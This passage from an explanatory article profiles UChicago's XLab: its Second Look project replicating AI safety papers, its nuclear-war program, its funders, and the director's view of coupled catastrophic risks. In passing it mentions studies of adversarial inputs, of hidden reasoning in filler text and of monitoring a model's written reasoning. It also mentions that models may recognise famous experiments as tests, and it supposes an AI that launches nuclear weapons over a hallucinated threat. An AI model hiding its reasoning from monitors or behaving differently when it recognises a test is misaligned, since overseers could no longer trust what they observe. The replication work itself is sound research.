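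Second Look rebuilds an experiment from the description in the paper and checks whether the same results appear. The team then looks for weaknesses, such as an effect that fails a statistical test, appears in only one family of AI models, or looks impressive only because the researchers compared it with a badly built alternative. If the results don't match, the team asks the original authors for help, since the mistake could be its own. If the two sides still disagree, the team will publish the authors' comments.

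Five criteria guide the choice of papers:

- **Narrative influence:** how much the paper shapes discussion of AI safety, government policy or the practices of AI companies.
- **Research dependence:** how much other important research relies on it.
- **Vulnerability:** how likely it seems that the result will fail to replicate or to apply more widely.
- **Difficulty:** how much time and money a replication would take.
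- **Recency:** how new the paper is, because a quick check can help researchers who are about to build on it.

The vulnerability criterion makes it hard to judge the whole field from Second Look's results. If the project picks papers that look shaky, they should fail to replicate more often than AI safety papers in general. The founder also sees a risk that a team told to find bad papers will find them, and expects most replications to turn up no more than a couple of very minor issues.

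Some readers doubted the need for the program. One asked for a case where an early replication would have saved other researchers a lot of work. The founder offered a paper by Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, on training a system to avoid harmful outputs. The example is awkward because Redwood's own researchers acknowledged that parts of their original account were misleading. Another reader suggested that AI companies already repeat important studies before using the methods. That may be true, but as the founder replied, outsiders don't see the results.

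For the 2026 pilot, the University of Chicago planned for seven fellows to replicate and report on 10 to 15 high-profile papers in ten weeks. By late summer Second Look had published at least four replications, with others on the way. One repeated a study of how small, deliberate changes to an input can fool a neural network. The fellows reproduced the study's three main claims in the same kind of miniature model, but some of the numbers differed. In one setting, the original models classified 31 percent of the altered inputs correctly, while the fellows' models classified about 50 percent correctly. The fellows attributed the gap to training their models for four times as long. They also noticed that the released code lacked attack settings described in the paper. The founder had predicted results much like this, but four replications are too few to test the prediction.

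Second Look's *Rerunning AI safety papers on every frontier release* links to the other three, which concern how models respond to hints, whether they can use meaningless filler text for hidden reasoning, and how far they can control their own internal states. The fellows found some of their most interesting results by trying old experiments on newer models. Google had studied whether people can monitor a model by reading the reasoning it writes before answering, and its findings still held for GPT-5.5, a far more capable model than the ones Google had tested.

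Second Look planned to continue this work in the fall with one part-time undergraduate, who would rerun selected experiments when a new model came out, usually for less than $5,000 a paper. A reader pointed out that new models may have learned about a famous experiment from their training data and recognize it as a test. A changed result could then reflect that knowledge rather than a change in behavior that matters for safety.

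Second Look had only seven fellows, but XLab is also small and expected 15 to 20 more in its Summer Research Fellowship. If the summer fellows had split evenly between AI and nuclear security, nearly two-thirds of the fellows in the two programs would have been working on AI. The even split is an assumption, but Second Look made AI a larger part of XLab's summer under any plausible division.

### The nuclear program

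XLab's best-known event, the Nobel Laureate Assembly for the Prevention of Nuclear War, took place in July 2025, two months after the lab received a grant tied to AI. Holz and two Nobel-winning physicists, Brian Schmidt and David Gross, proposed the meeting, according to Physics Today's *Nobel laureates issue declaration for the prevention of nuclear war*. UChicago News' *Nobel laureates, other experts sound alarm on mounting risks of nuclear war* reported that a group including 13 laureates and 40 nuclear experts issued a declaration with 13 calls to action.

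*The Nobel Laureate Assembly Declaration for the Prevention of Nuclear War* (2025), published by the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, describes nuclear war as the only challenge that "could end civilization in an afternoon". That was the signers' view, not an official position of XLab, but a lab that had decided to concentrate on AI would have been an odd choice of organizer. Holz complained, in remarks quoted by CBS News (2025), that as the nuclear danger grew, "the world's attention has been distracted by other things", though he did not name AI as one of them.

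In 2026 the University of Chicago planned to continue this work and advertised for a nuclear program lead. The lead would direct research, teaching and public communication on nuclear risk, organize successors to the Assembly, and find students interested in the subject and help them get their work published. Under this plan, nuclear risk would have its own staff member and a budget for that person to track, much as Second Look had.

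Another 2026 job notice, for a project associate, is only limited evidence of a narrower focus on AI. The University of Chicago preferred applicants with knowledge of AI and AI safety, national security policy, or global catastrophic risk studies, but required none of these.

### Funders, students and the director

Pressure toward AI could have come from XLab's main funder. In its notice of the 2024 grant, Good Ventures described the fellows as students "focused on reducing existential risks" and did not mention AI. A year later, it described their projects as "in AI and other existential risk areas". That grant came from Open Philanthropy's request for work on advanced AI. The request was meant to get more people trained to work on the risks.

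Open Philanthropy awarded that grant in May 2025, after applications for the summer had closed, so it could not have shaped the 2025 list of subjects. XLab's next call, for 2026, was the narrower one. XLab may have narrowed it because of the funding. But the funder still mentioned other risks, and XLab kept nuclear security, which is hard to explain if it simply wanted to please a funder interested in AI. The request may just have been the most convenient source of money for a program Open Philanthropy already supported. The fellowship's other known funder, the Future of Life Institute, had not singled out AI in its 2023 grant summary.

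Some students want more focus on AI. According to Physics Today, the undergraduate AI safety group invites speakers, runs research groups and has its own fellowship for students learning about AI governance, security and safety. Student interest goes back at least to the 2022 stairwell meetings that *Salad Days* describes, but it is unclear whether the current group grew out of them.

Other students came to XLab for its range of subjects. Of six comments from 2023 fellows that XLab used to advertise the next summer's program, four mentioned AI, but one of the four also praised the chance to learn about "unfamiliar areas like nuclear and biotech threats". XLab naturally chose flattering comments, but they suggest that people working on AI valued having colleagues who worked on something else, as Holz has said his students do.

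Student interest is only one of Holz's reasons for wanting to study the threats together. Early in 2026 he asked Shapira to imagine an AI system in control of nuclear weapons that hallucinates a threat, or otherwise goes wrong, and launches them. He asked whether AI or nuclear weapons would then have ended civilization. He sees climate change similarly. He accepted that over the next few decades it would probably kill fewer people directly than a nuclear war would, but it could drive hundreds of millions of people from their homes and start fights over water and farmland, one of which could turn nuclear. He would judge the danger of climate change by comparing the world with an imagined one in which it wasn't happening.

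He has been trying to turn this into an equation for the probability of doomsday. He said that estimating each threat separately gives reasonable-sounding numbers, but even "very mild couplings" between the threats change the total radically. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of nuclear war over a century is 10 percent if climate change causes no serious conflict and 30 percent if it does, and that the two cases are equally likely. The overall chance is then 20 percent, twice what it would be without the conflict, and this doesn't include any deaths caused directly by climate change.

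Holz estimates that the chance of civilization ending over roughly the next century is most likely 30 or 40 percent, and perhaps as high as 50. He included every cause, whereas people who ask for such estimates often mean the risk from AI alone. He also told Shapira that the Doomsday Clock's scientists worry about AI partly because it might pursue goals its makers did not intend, even if they don't list that reason explicitly. He therefore argues for breadth without dismissing the danger from AI.

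It fits the 2026 fellowship, in which XLab treated the overlap between AI and nuclear security as a separate subject. But it fits the loss of biosecurity as a topic much less well, because AI could help someone make or spread a pathogen, and only two years earlier XLab had given applicants a study of that danger as an example of the work it wanted.
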